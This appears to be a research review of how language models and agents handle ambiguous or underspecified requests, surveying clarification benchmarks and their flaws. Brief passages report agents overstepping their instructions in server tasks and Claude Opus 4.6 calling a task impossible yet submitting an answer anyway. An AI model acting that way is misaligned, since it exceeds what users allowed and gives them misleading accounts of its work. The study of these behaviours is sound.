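
Models may detect ambiguity that their stated judgments miss. As a model processes a question, it computes long lists of numbers called internal states, and researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to find a pattern in them. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained probes on three small open models. They averaged the numbers at one layer over all the words of a question, trained the probe on 400 ambiguous and 400 clear questions, and tested it on 1,000 of each. On AmbigQA, the probe was right 91% to 95% of the time.

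Just a few numbers in the list, which the paper calls neurons, carried most of the signal, with one each in Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B and three in Llama 3.1 8B. Zhang and colleagues then changed these numbers while the models processed ambiguous questions that they normally answered outright. Changing the three numbers in Llama turned 52% of its answers into refusals or requests for clarification. Changing the one in Gemma did this for 13%.

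These models may detect ambiguity far more often than their answers show, but the probe could be picking up something else. The clear questions in this study were rewrites of ambiguous ones. For example, "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" counted as ambiguous, and "Who won MVP at the NBA All-Star game in 2018?" as clear. The rewrites contain more detail, so a probe could do well by detecting names, dates and length. The signal also appears within the first few layers, which fits a surface feature better than a judgment that depends on information about several All-Star games.

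Zhang and colleagues checked the probe on 1,000 questions from a quiz collection, and it classed 89% to 99% of them as clear. Quiz questions are usually long and specific too, so this check is inconclusive. A better test would compare ambiguous questions with ones that were already clear when people typed them, like the 425 in Su and Cardie's sample.

The experiment in changing the models' behaviour has a similar gap. Zhang and colleagues found the direction of the change by comparing questions the model had declined to answer with clear ones it had answered, so the change may make the model more likely to decline questions in general. They don't report its effect on clear questions. Earlier work on probes for truthfulness, cited in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), gives another reason for caution, because those probes carried over between similar tasks but failed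 on very different ones.

### Finding the one missing fact

A model that has noticed a gap still has to work out what would fill it. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests this ability almost in isolation. Its problems are underspecified in the exact sense that this report introduced with the swimming animals, and each can be solved once a single missing value is known. For example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the problem is to find how many she has left. The model can choose to ask nothing, ask how many eggs Janet had at first, or ask how many she ate. Only asking how many she had at first helps, because the problem already gives the number she ate.

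The harder problems come from logic and planning. In the logic set, the model gets rules such as "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn" and a few facts about Alice. It must find the one additional fact that would determine whether she has some other property. In the planning set, the model is shown part of an arrangement of blocks and must find the missing information required to plan the shortest way to a goal. Some planning problems need no question, and the correct answer is to say so. The model chooses from an average of 38 options in the logic set and 46 in the planning set.

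The best models in early 2025 got over 90% of the school mathematics problems right. The best result was 50% on logic, from OpenAI's o1-preview, and 47% on planning, from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. A mechanical search that worked backwards from the goal, up to ten steps deep, found the missing fact in 99.8% of the logic problems and 94% of the planning ones.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the models chose the wrong questions only because they couldn't solve the underlying problems. They restored the missing fact, had each model solve the complete problem, and scored its choice of question only on the problems it had solved. This made almost no difference on logic, so a model can solve a complete problem without being able to identify what an incomplete one lacks. GPT-4o solved every complete logic problem in at least one version and still picked the right question only 27%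 of the time. On planning, the restriction raised Gemini's score from 47% to 54%, so weak planning explains some of the failures there.

The models in this test are long out of date, and reasoning has improved so much since then that the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The test was also easier than real use in one respect, because the model was told that a question might be necessary and was given a list of the candidates. A user's request includes neither.

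### Newer models

Tests from late 2026 suggest that language models still guess by default. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, November 2026) tested models including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, neither of which was its company's newest by then. The study used ambiguous questions from AmbigQA and ambiguous database queries and chart requests, with a separate test case for each reading. The prompts didn't mention ambiguity. A simulated user had a short list of requirements and revealed one only if the model asked about it or got it wrong.

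GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 usually answered on the first turn. On AmbigQA, GPT-5.4 made an average of 0.81 wrong assumptions per conversation and Claude made 0.88. Both rarely asked repeated or irrelevant questions. Dutta and colleagues call a conversation clean if it has none of these problems, and 31.8% of GPT-5.4's conversations and 30.5% of Claude's were clean.

The AmbigQA part had 1,142 questions with 3,649 readings in total. A model that never asked, but always answered one valid reading of each question correctly, would have a clean conversation for exactly one reading per question, or 31.3% of the cases. Both models' rates were within a point of that, so on this measure they did no better than this hypothetical model.

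Guessing looks worse in this test than it would in practice, because the test counts every reading equally, however unusual. People more often mean the obvious reading, which models are good at guessing. In Zhang and Choi's older results, GPT-3 without clarification answered 23% of ambiguous AmbigQA questions correctly when all readings counted equally, and 52% when readings were weighted by the answers the original annotators had given.

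Dutta and colleagues also used IntentSim to decide when GPT-5.4 should ask. The rate of clean conversations fell by 2 points on AmbigQA and moved by less than a point on the other two sets. A plain instruction to ask about any ambiguity cut wrong assumptions on AmbigQA from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation, but the model then asked so many repeated and irrelevant questions that the clean rate dropped to 24.6%. A more detailed prompt produced the highest clean rate, 39.5%. Dutta and colleagues wrote it using an automated review of 600 conversations from the same three test sets, so some of the gain may not carry over to other requests. GPT-5.4 can evidently ask when instructed to, but it has trouble judging when a question is worthwhile.

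In a test on company accounts, by contrast, the models did ask questions. For *FinInteract*, Wang, Kwok and colleagues (2026) wrote 173 questions in English and Chinese about figures in official filings. Each question has at least two defensible answers. Meta's operating income for 2023, for instance, was $46.75 billion for the whole company and $62.87 billion for its group of apps alone. The models could search the filings and put yes-or-no questions to a simulated user who had one reading in mind.

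GPT-5 asked at least one question in 99% of cases, and 86% of its questions were about the right kind of ambiguity, such as which part of the company the user meant. It still gave the intended answer only 20% of the time. Newer models did better on a sample of 50 questions, but the best, Claude Sonnet 5, scored only 44% when it could ask questions, compared with 46% when it could search but not ask. GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 also did slightly worse when they could ask. When Wang and colleagues told five of the older and smaller models which reading the user had in mind, all five scored between 90% and 95%. The models had the figures and could read them, so they were failing either to get the right information from the user or to apply it.

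Wang and colleagues attribute most of the problem to applying it. They also found that forcing GPT-5 through four rounds of questions cut its score from 20% to 1.5%, which they connect with earlier evidence that models lose track over long conversations. But the 86% may overstate how good the questions were. A question counted as well aimed if it touched on any kind of ambiguity actually present, so one that mentioned the period, the business unit and the accounting basis together would nearly always pass.

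The simulated user could also answer only yes, no or "I don't know". Half of the questions had four or more readings, so one reply often couldn't identify the intended one. Wang and colleagues also made guessing less likely to succeed by discarding any question for which a model found the intended reading unaided in two or more of ten attempts. This left readings that models rarely reach on their own. Some of these choices look odd. In the Meta example, the paper treats the figure for the apps as the one a non-expert would assume, though most people who ask about Meta's income probably mean the whole company. People who took the same test on 50 questions always asked something and got 30% right.

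## What do coding agents do with incomplete specifications?

Programming makes silent guesses fairly easy to study. A coding agent gets a description of a bug or feature, reads the existing code, edits it and runs it. Automated tests then check whether the software behaves as intended. Researchers can remove part of the description and count how many more tasks the agent fails. Ordinary coding benchmarks don't remove information this way, and they give an agent that guesses a missing requirement correctly the same score as one that asked. Since 2025, several groups have built benchmarks that withhold information and give the agent someone to ask. Scores on these benchmarks have risen a great deal, but mostly when the agent is told to ask.

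### Bug reports with the details removed

*AMBIG-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) started from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests ("issues") from 12 open-source Python projects. Human reviewers had already removed issues too vague to solve. GPT-4o then rewrote each of the 500 as a short summary that kept the technical terms but dropped most of the detail, especially code snippets and error messages.

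The agents worked on each issue in three settings. In the full setting, they got the original text. In the hidden setting, they got only the summary and couldn't ask questions. In the interactive setting, they got the summary and could question a simulated user, also GPT-4o, which had the original issue and the names of the files to change. If an agent asked for anything else, the simulated user replied that it didn't have that information.

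The models almost never asked questions unless instructed to, so the prompt in the interactive setting required them to. All six models then solved significantly more issues than in the hidden setting, but significantly fewer than with the full text. The largest relative gain was 74%, which would raise a 20% success rate in the hidden setting to about 35%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on full issues, compared with 59% for DeepSeek-V2 and 54% for Llama 3.1 70B. Sonnet 4 took more steps when it could ask questions, averaging 75 compared with 65 when it couldn't.

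The models differed in how they asked questions. Sonnet 4 explored the code first and then asked roughly four questions, mostly about how the software should behave. Qwen 3 Coder asked six and obtained about the same amount of information. DeepSeek-V2 asked straight away, often about implementation details that the person reporting a bug wouldn't know. Llama asked questions that were too general to help much, such as "Are there any existing workarounds?" Some models also benefited more from the answers than others. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 39.6% of the issues and the smaller Haiku 3.5 solved 26.8%, although they obtained nearly identical amounts of information.

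A second experiment tested whether the models could tell when a question was necessary. Each agent received either the full issue or the summary, chosen at random, and one of three instructions. The neutral instruction said the agent could ask if anything was unclear, and the strongest said asking was critical to success. The table shows how often each model asked under these two instructions.

| Model | Neutral: summaries | Neutral: full issues | Strong: summaries | Strong: full issues |
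|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the strong instruction, Sonnet 4 reached 89% accuracy, the figure the paper highlights. With the neutral instruction, it reached 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. Encouragement mostly changed how much the other models asked and had little effect on whether they asked about the right issues. DeepSeek-V2 asked less when the prompt pushed for more questions. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it solves about as many ordinary SWE-Bench issues as Sonnet 4.

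The summaries were short and contained almost no code, while the originals were long and detailed. Most of these models failed to tell them apart, even though appearance alone would have been enough.

### Splitting the work between two agents

An agent that must both fix code and notice missing information may do the second job badly. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) split these jobs between two agents. One edits the code, and the other follows the record of its work and looks for missing information. On shortened SWE-Bench issues with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair solved 69.4%, compared with 61.2% for a single agent doing both jobs.

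Daniel Vaughan's *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026) gives more figures from the study. Sonnet 4.5 solved 54.8% of the shortened issues without asking questions and 70.4% with the full text, so the pair recovered nearly everything lost by shortening the issues. The pair asked on 69% of the tasks, with about three questions per task. On the rest it solved 76.9%, close to the 77.6% for the version that couldn't ask, so it lost almost nothing by not asking. The same arrangement with Kimi K2.6 also solved 69.4%, but it asked on 87% of tasks and averaged nearly nine questions.

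The agent that never asked questions still solved 78% as many issues as the one with the full text. Agents can evidently recover much of the missing information from the code, so shortened issues are only a mild test of their ability to ask clarifying questions.

Guessing works far worse on small, self-contained programming problems, which have no surrounding code to consult. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) used GPT-4o to alter 750 such problems by removing the goal, removing a technical requirement, or replacing a precise term with a vague one. Vaughan reports that 8.9% of models' solutions passed with the altered versions and 89.0% with full clarification. Vague terms hurt performance the most. ClarEval also uses scripted conversations to measure how many of the necessary points an agent asks about and how many turns this takes. GPT-5-Coder obtained the missing requirements in 1.5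 turns on average and Qwen2.5-Coder in 2.4.

ClarifyCodeBench, a July 2026 benchmark by Fang, Jin and colleagues, measures whether models ask about incomplete specifications before writing code. According to Daniel Vaughan's *ClarifyCodeBench and the Clarification Gap* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 2.2 rounds of questions per problem, GPT-5 0.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.3. On a score that rewards asking the key questions early, DeepSeek-V3.2 came first with 0.30 and Sonnet 4.5 got 0.12, so models that were good at coding weren't necessarily good at asking questions.

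*CONTRA* (2026) used the same benchmark with four agents, including ones built on GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5. It found that methods that leave the decision to the model, including the one from *Ask or Assume?*, often miss necessary questions. Its own method gathers many possible questions, then keeps those whose answers would change what the program does. With a limit of five questions, this method did best for all four agents.

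### Gaps that appear only during the work

Programmers often discover what a request leaves open only after they start working on it. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) recreates this situation in a test of 300 tasks, which Scale AI released in April 2026. The agent must change a large software project in half of the tasks and answer a question by writing a database query in SQL in the other half.

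Human annotators placed three to five gaps in every task, 1,131 in all. Of the gaps, 42% are missing values that the task requires. For example, one question asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without specifying how quick they must be. Another 36% are ambiguous requests, and 22% are contradictions, such as a question about schools in northern California that names southern ones.

Most gaps aren't apparent from the task description alone. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database and its documentation, and 11% when it had only the description. The annotators rejected any gap that an experienced developer could fill with a common default, such as three retries. A task stayed in the set only if reference models passed it at most 5% of the time without asking clarifying questions.

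An agent asks questions through a tool called ask_human, where another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, answers in place of a person. That model compares each question with a list of the gaps in the task. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the missing information. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". If a question covers several gaps, the tool returns the information for only one.

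Trinh and colleagues score the questions with a measure they call Ask-F1, which combines two fractions:

precision = relevant questions ÷ all questions asked

recall = gaps resolved ÷ all gaps in the task

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low if either is low. In the paper's example, a task has five gaps and an agent resolves four of them with 50 questions. Recall is 4/5, or 80%, and precision is 4/50, or 8%. Ask-F1 is then 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 ÷ 0.88, or about 14.5%, whereas an ordinary average would be 44%. If the agent had resolved the same four gaps with six questions, precision would be 67% and Ask-F1 73%.

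Pass@3 is the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly in at least one of three attempts. Across both kinds of task, models scored 75–89% when they had all the information from the start and 4–24% when they had to ask for what was missing.

| Model and task type | Pass@3, full information | Pass@3, must ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
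| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |

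The drop in success makes the models' questions look worse than they were, because a task fails if even one gap stays open. Suppose an agent resolves each gap with a probability of 61%, as Claude did on the database tasks. It would resolve all four gaps in a typical task 14% of the time (0.61⁴). Over three independent attempts, it would have a 36% chance of doing so at least once, close to Claude's actual 39.3%. Leaving 39% of gaps unresolved is therefore enough to produce most of the drop.

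### How each model family failed

Trinh and colleagues had a language model sort more than 3,600 failed runs by type. The GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task and usually proceeded on a wrong assumption. In one run, GPT-5.4 used a column called "economic_resilience" to represent "stable economic conditions", even though, according to the documentation, that column did not exist in the production database.

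Gemini 3.1 Pro asked an average of 6.6 questions on database tasks, many of them too broad to count as relevant, but only 2.7 on software tasks. When it could ask questions on the database tasks, the number of failures in which it explored at length but never ran the decisive query fell from 28 to 3. Queries with wrong details rose from 38% to 82% of its failures in using tools, which the paper presents as a shift towards wrong actions, but the number of failures from wrong details also fell, from 19 to 14.

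Claude Opus 4.6 explored the most and used up to five times as much text as the other models. Trinh and colleagues describe it as detecting uncertainty without resolving it, because it would state that a task was impossible and then submit an answer anyway. They report this behavior in 45% of one class of failures, but that figure comes from only 20 database runs in which Claude could not ask questions. When it could ask, the share was still 40%, also of 20 runs.

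The paper treats these patterns as lasting traits of each model family. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the next month, gives reason to doubt this. It ran newer models in commercial harnesses, and some behaved differently from before. GPT-5.5, for instance, asked early in the harness used for the original test, but in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, it explored more before asking.

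Most of the commercial harnesses include a tool for asking the user questions, but the agents seldom used it. Tuned instructions raised the success rate of Codex with GPT-5.5 from 7% to 53%, but the same effort raised that of Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 only from 3% to 15%. Codex responded best to blunt commands, such as a warning that it would fail if it did not ask. Claude Code improved more when the instructions forbade it to infer answers from the existing code. That rule suits a test whose answers are never in the code, but in ordinary work it would make an agent ask about things it could have looked up.

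### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on HiL-Bench tasks. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of each task, it also received points equal to the share of gaps it had found. If it found three of four gaps with five questions, it would score 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 0.75 = 1.45 points.

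They trained separate versions for database and software tasks, each on 120 tasks, and tested them on 30 others of each kind. Precision, recall and the share of tasks completed all rose. Each version also asked better questions on the other kind of task, although these gains were smaller.

The reward did not depend on whether the finished work was correct, so the rise in completed tasks supports the view that the model had been completing fewer tasks because it didn't ask enough questions. The transfer between database queries and software also makes it unlikely that the model had just memorised typical gaps. But the test had only 30 tasks, so each one changes the score by more than three percentage points.

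The experiment provides less evidence about when a model should not ask. Every task had at least three gaps, so the model never saw a complete request that called for no questions. The reward also favored asking. With four gaps, a question that uncovers a new one adds 0.3 plus 0.25 to the reward, and one that doesn't subtracts 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward whenever the chance of uncovering a new gap is above about 15%, though a busy user might prefer a higher threshold.

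### The leaderboard in December 2026

Newer models score much higher on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model when the benchmark launched, scored 38.33. On 5 December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the leaderboard with 79.67, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.33 and Grok 4.7 with 76.00. The margins of error for these three are more than four points either way, so their order is uncertain.

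The leaderboard doesn't label these scores, and the accompanying text still describes the results from April. The current scores are almost certainly pass@3. 79.67% is 239 of 300 tasks, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex have 9.67% and 4.33%, close to their success rates at launch and far below their Ask-F1 scores, which were above 22%. But Opus 4.6 had 24% at launch, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, now at 35.33%, had about 20%. Scale Labs doesn't explain these increases, so the current scores can be compared with each other but not with the published results.

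Scores in the table have risen a lot, but unevenly. GPT-5.5 scored 39.67, its successor GPT-5.6 Sol 32.33, and GPT-6 Astra 65.32. Claude Opus 4.8 scored lower than Opus 4.7, and Opus 5 then reached 57.00. Because reference models could pass almost none of these tasks without asking, the high scores mean that the best models now find every gap in most tasks on at least one of three attempts.

A user normally gets one attempt. If Muse Wonder's three attempts at each task were independent and equally likely to succeed, a pass@3 of 79.67% would correspond to a success rate of 41% per attempt. Tasks differ in difficulty, so the true rate is between 41% and 80%. The ranking also doesn't show how many questions the leading models needed. Their prompt said that a knowledgeable person was available and told them to ask about anything they couldn't resolve. Since 200 of the 300 tasks are public, some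 developers may have trained on them or on similar ones.

### Building software for a client

The benchmarks so far start from complete descriptions and remove parts of them. *SWE-CLAR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) instead starts from requests that real clients had left incomplete. It uses 100 software jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000 in total. GPT-6 Astra read the messages between each client and freelancer and extracted what the client turned out to want. The tasks use invented business records in place of the clients' own.

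The agent begins with the incomplete request and some project files. It can ask a simulated client as many questions as it likes. The client is played by GPT-5.6 Luna and has the complete requirements. A supervising model checks each reply before the agent sees it. When the agent decides it knows enough, the conversation ends and it must build the software without further help. The agent passes a task only if its software passes every acceptance test.

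GPT-6 Astra passed 67% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 60%. GLM-5.3 Flash came last of nine models with 39%. Astra's lead is within the margin of error. Astra may also have had an advantage because it helped write the requirements, the tests and the reference solutions.

Li and colleagues also measured success for two of the cheaper models with no conversation and with the complete requirements from the start. They scored the agent's understanding separately by asking it about each requirement.

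| Model and measure | No conversation | After asking the client | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, tasks passed | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, understanding | 41.4% | 71.8% | 93.1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, tasks passed | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, understanding | 35.1% | 73.2% | 96.2% |

Talking to the client closed 62% of the gap for Luna and about half of it for Flash. Luna failed a quarter of the tasks even when the specification was complete, so some failures in the main results are probably ordinary programming errors.

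Averaged over conversations of typical length, the models obtained full details of only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the request. There was no limit on questions, so they stopped because they judged that they had enough information. Their understanding scores are higher than these figures because they could infer some of the remaining requirements from the project files.

### Why understanding gets its own score

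Software can fail its tests because the agent misunderstood the client or because it wrote faulty code, and the test results don't show which. Software can also pass by luck. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 512 questions about the requirements, with reference answers, and used a model to grade the agent's understanding against those answers.

These questions are hard to time because a question can reveal the requirement it asks about. In a task about bookings, "Which cancellations qualify for a refund?" reveals to the agent that some don't qualify. Li and colleagues avoid this by copying the agent's state at the end of the conversation. One copy builds the software, the other answers the questions, and neither sees the other's work.

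Across the nine models, the software met 86% to 91% of the requirements that the agent had explained correctly, and 34% to 68% of those it had explained incorrectly. In 6% to 8% of all cases, the agent explained a requirement correctly and then built something that violated it. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly explained that malformed historical data should cause an error. But its program first converted the input to a list, which turned the malformed data into a valid empty history, so no error appeared.

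Even when the client had fully explained a requirement, the models described it wrongly 3% to 6% of the time and incompletely another 2% to 15% of the time. But they never fully asked about a much larger share of requirements, so improving their questions would probably help more than improving how they interpret the answers.

Li and colleagues also let the two cheaper models keep asking questions while writing the code. Luna's success rate fell from 49% to 26% and Flash's from 39% to 13%, and both models' understanding scores fell too. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents mixed up old assumptions with newer answers, but they didn't test this explanation.

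The result appears to conflict with HiL-Bench, where agents had to start work before they could see most of the gaps. The two are compatible if exploring and building count as separate stages. In SWE-Clar, an agent could read all the project files before its conversation with the client ended, so it could find gaps without first writing code that later answers would overturn. The comparison included only these two models, so it is unknown how stronger models would handle questions during the work.

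### Artificial gaps and cooperative users

When researchers remove a known detail from a request, they know the correct answer to the agent's question, but this method also limits which kinds of gap they can study. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their summaries with real issues that human reviewers had marked as underspecified. The real issues contained more code, error messages and links, along with half-finished thoughts. Their gaps may be harder to notice than gaps in the summaries, because a request full of technical detail can look complete and still omit an essential fact. Vijayvargiya and colleagues didn't test agents on the real issues because nobody had verified complete versions.

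ClarEval gives weak evidence that its artificial gaps are realistic. Two experts rated the naturalness of 50 of its requests at 4.12 out of 5, compared with 4.25 for real programmers' questions. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the sample is too small to establish that the two are equally natural. Requests that sound natural might still not omit the same things that real programmers do.

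Gaps in a specification can also be unintentional. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, found underspecified prompts in 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark whose creators wrote and reviewed the prompts. It counted a requirement as ambiguous if the prompt didn't state it and most models with otherwise passing solutions left it out. In one case, adding an example and a sentence about how two scrolling settings relate would have fixed the prompt. The prompt writers presumably didn't notice that anything was missing, and real users often don't either.

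In HiL-Bench, every gap must have a single definite answer that the agent couldn't have guessed. LHAW, another benchmark from Scale Labs, is less strict. Before deciding what to remove, it rates each detail by how easily an agent could recover it. HiL-Bench's rule keeps the scoring unambiguous, but it excludes two common situations, one where a sensible default would do and a question would waste the user's time, and another where the user hasn't decided yet and the agent would have to help her choose.

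The simulated users are also unusually helpful. They reply at once, never tire of questions and have the complete specification. The tool in HiL-Bench flags irrelevant questions, so the agent can try again, whereas a person might give a vague answer to a vague question. In SWE-Clar, the supervising model sent back 561 of the simulated client's 4,418 draft replies, about 300 of which were wrong. A real client may make similar mistakes with nobody checking, and people also answer in ways that simulations seldom imitate.

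Finally, these benchmarks count a misplaced button and a deleted database as equal failures, so they don't show whether agents take more care when a mistake would do more damage. In their tests of server chores, Ji and colleagues used 69 families of tasks based on real incidents and varied the signs of how much damage an action could do. These signs only weakly affected how often five widely used agent set-ups overstepped their instructions.

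## What do search, planning and robot agents do with incomplete requests?

A coding agent can recover many missing details from the surrounding code. Agents outside programming more often need information only the user has, such as which of two games the user half remembers or when a driver has to be back. They can proceed without this information, and the result usually looks complete.

### Searching instead of asking

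Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) introduced DiscoBench in *When Search Agents Should Ask*. It tests agents that answer questions through a series of web searches. Each question is a chain in which one answer leads to the next search. Tao and colleagues started with clear chains and made some of the links ambiguous. One chain begins with a game by the studio Pathea Games that won a bronze prize at the GWB Indie Game Awards. The ambiguous version says only that the game "won an award", which fits both *My Time at Portia* and *My Time at Sandrock*. The next step is to find the game's publisher, so an agent that picks the wrong game can still find one and continue with no sign of a mistake.

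The 211 questions are mostly in Chinese and contain 463 gaps, about 2.2 each. Some gaps are rankings the user hasn't specified. A city with one of the "top three" beer festivals, for example, could be Munich in a world ranking or Harbin in a Chinese one. Other gaps are false details, such as an invented nickname for the Netherlands. If the agent asks about a gap, a simulated user supplies the missing clue.

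When the prompt didn't mention ambiguity, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro asked the most questions, 0.84 per task, and got the most answers right, 43.1%. Claude Opus 4.7 asked 0.58 questions per task and Qwen3.6-Max only 0.07. Reminding the models to watch for ambiguity made them ask more, but average accuracy across ten models rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 40.8% to 81.0% when the questions were unambiguous.

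Tao and colleagues then compared what nine models did at 146 gaps that all of them had reached.

| What the agent did at the gap | Share resolved correctly |
|---|---|
| Guessed after three searches or fewer | 56.5% |
| Guessed after more than three searches | 51.9% |
| Searched, then asked | 93.4% |

They interpret the middle row as agents failing to ask about their uncertainty, because an agent that keeps searching has probably noticed that several answers fit. The two kinds of guessing differ by less than five points. This is weak evidence that searching does harm, because agents presumably search longest at the gaps they find hardest, and one of the nine models did slightly better when it searched more. Asking has a much larger advantage, although the simulated user's clues were written to resolve the ambiguity.

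### Preferences and tools

Users may also have preferences that they don't think to mention. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models as travel agents. The simulated user begins with a bare request for, say, a flight and a hotel, and hints at a preference only when the agent asks about it or has made no progress for several turns. For example, a user who wants a direct flight might say that their schedule is tight and they like to spend little time in transit. The agent then picks one option for each part of the trip. The best option scores 1, other acceptable options score 0.8, and the rest score 0.

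GPT-4o had the highest average score, 0.33. Each part of the trip had one best option (scored 1), three acceptable ones (0.8 each) and 15 others (0), so picking at random would average about 0.18. Four of the 11 models scored about that or less. Claude Sonnet 4 uncovered the most preferences by asking questions (26%) but scored slightly lower than GPT-4o, so it didn't make full use of the answers.

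Qian and colleagues also let the agents submit several options and counted only the best one. GPT-4o's score rose to 0.71 because it covered more possibilities, even though the share of user preferences it drew out fell from 24% to 13%. Longer conversations didn't reliably help. These models are old, but GPT-4o's result shows why a good final score is poor evidence that an agent asked good questions.

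An early study of tool use, *Learning to Ask* (2024), sorted unclear instructions into four types, including those with missing information, references that could mean several things, or errors. Prompting the model to ask questions when necessary improved its performance. All the test instructions were unclear, so the study couldn't measure whether the prompt caused needless questions.

*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for users who leave out requirements. In tasks that asked for information, where omissions were most common, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a question in more than 5% of runs. Of the 609 questions the models asked, 24% were about something the user had left out, 53% were about something the user had already stated, and the rest were unrelated to any requirement.

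### Which missing facts change the plan?

A question about missing information is useless if the answer wouldn't change what the agent does. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measures this with Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks such as routing vehicles, rostering nurses and blending sweets. The agent gets a short request, the organisation's records and a solver, a program that finds the best plan under given rules. Before submitting a plan, the agent can question an "operator" (played by a person or a model) who has facts that the records lack.

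In one task from Tang and colleagues' benchmark, two vehicles must collect passengers. The records list an 11:40 return deadline for vehicle 1, but today's deadline is 10:00, which changes the best route. Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, which sounds just as important but doesn't change the best route. The researchers call this second kind of fact a twin. The benchmark has 95 twins and 131 facts that change the plan once everything else is known.

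To calculate how much a fact matters, they first give each plan a loss. A plan that can't be carried out has a loss of 1. For any other plan, the loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best possible plan, up to 1. The regret of not knowing a fact is then

regret = the minimum, over all plans, of max(loss if the records are right, loss if the hidden fact holds)

Suppose the shortest route is 100 km but gets vehicle 1 back too late for a 10:00 deadline, and the shortest route that meets the deadline is 120 km. An agent that doesn't know about the deadline risks a loss of 1 if it picks the 100 km route, but only 0.2 if it picks the 120 km route, because it may drive 20 km further than necessary. The regret is therefore 0.2. If some 100 km route also met the deadline, the regret would be 0, and the agent wouldn't need to ask.

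A fact can have a large effect on profit and still have no regret if it doesn't change the best decision. In the sweet-blending task, the best blend earns $2,800 at today's prices and would earn $3,250 with the old price of glucose syrup. The blend is the same in both cases, so asking about that price gains nothing. The price of maltose does change the best blend, and its regret is 0.093. A fact's value also depends on what else the agent knows. The deadline for vehicle 1 has a regret of 0.353 for an agent that knows only the records, but 0.007 for one that knows all the other facts.

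Tang and colleagues tested four models, using a simulated operator in the main runs. The researchers told the agents that their first plan would be carried out. The last two columns in the table show the share of facts the operator had revealed by the time the agent gave that plan.

| Model | Questions per task | First plan infeasible | Average loss | Average loss with all facts | Facts that mattered | Twins |
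|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

The paper reports that 5% to 28% of first plans were infeasible when the models had all the facts from the start. That range is slightly too high to fit the losses in the table, because every infeasible plan counts as a loss of 1, but either way it is far below 58% to 98%. The models could mostly solve the problems when they had all the facts.

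The three models that asked regularly learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the twins. This small preference for facts that mattered disappeared on the 17 larger tasks where the solver could prove which plan was best. On those tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task and learned 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the twins.

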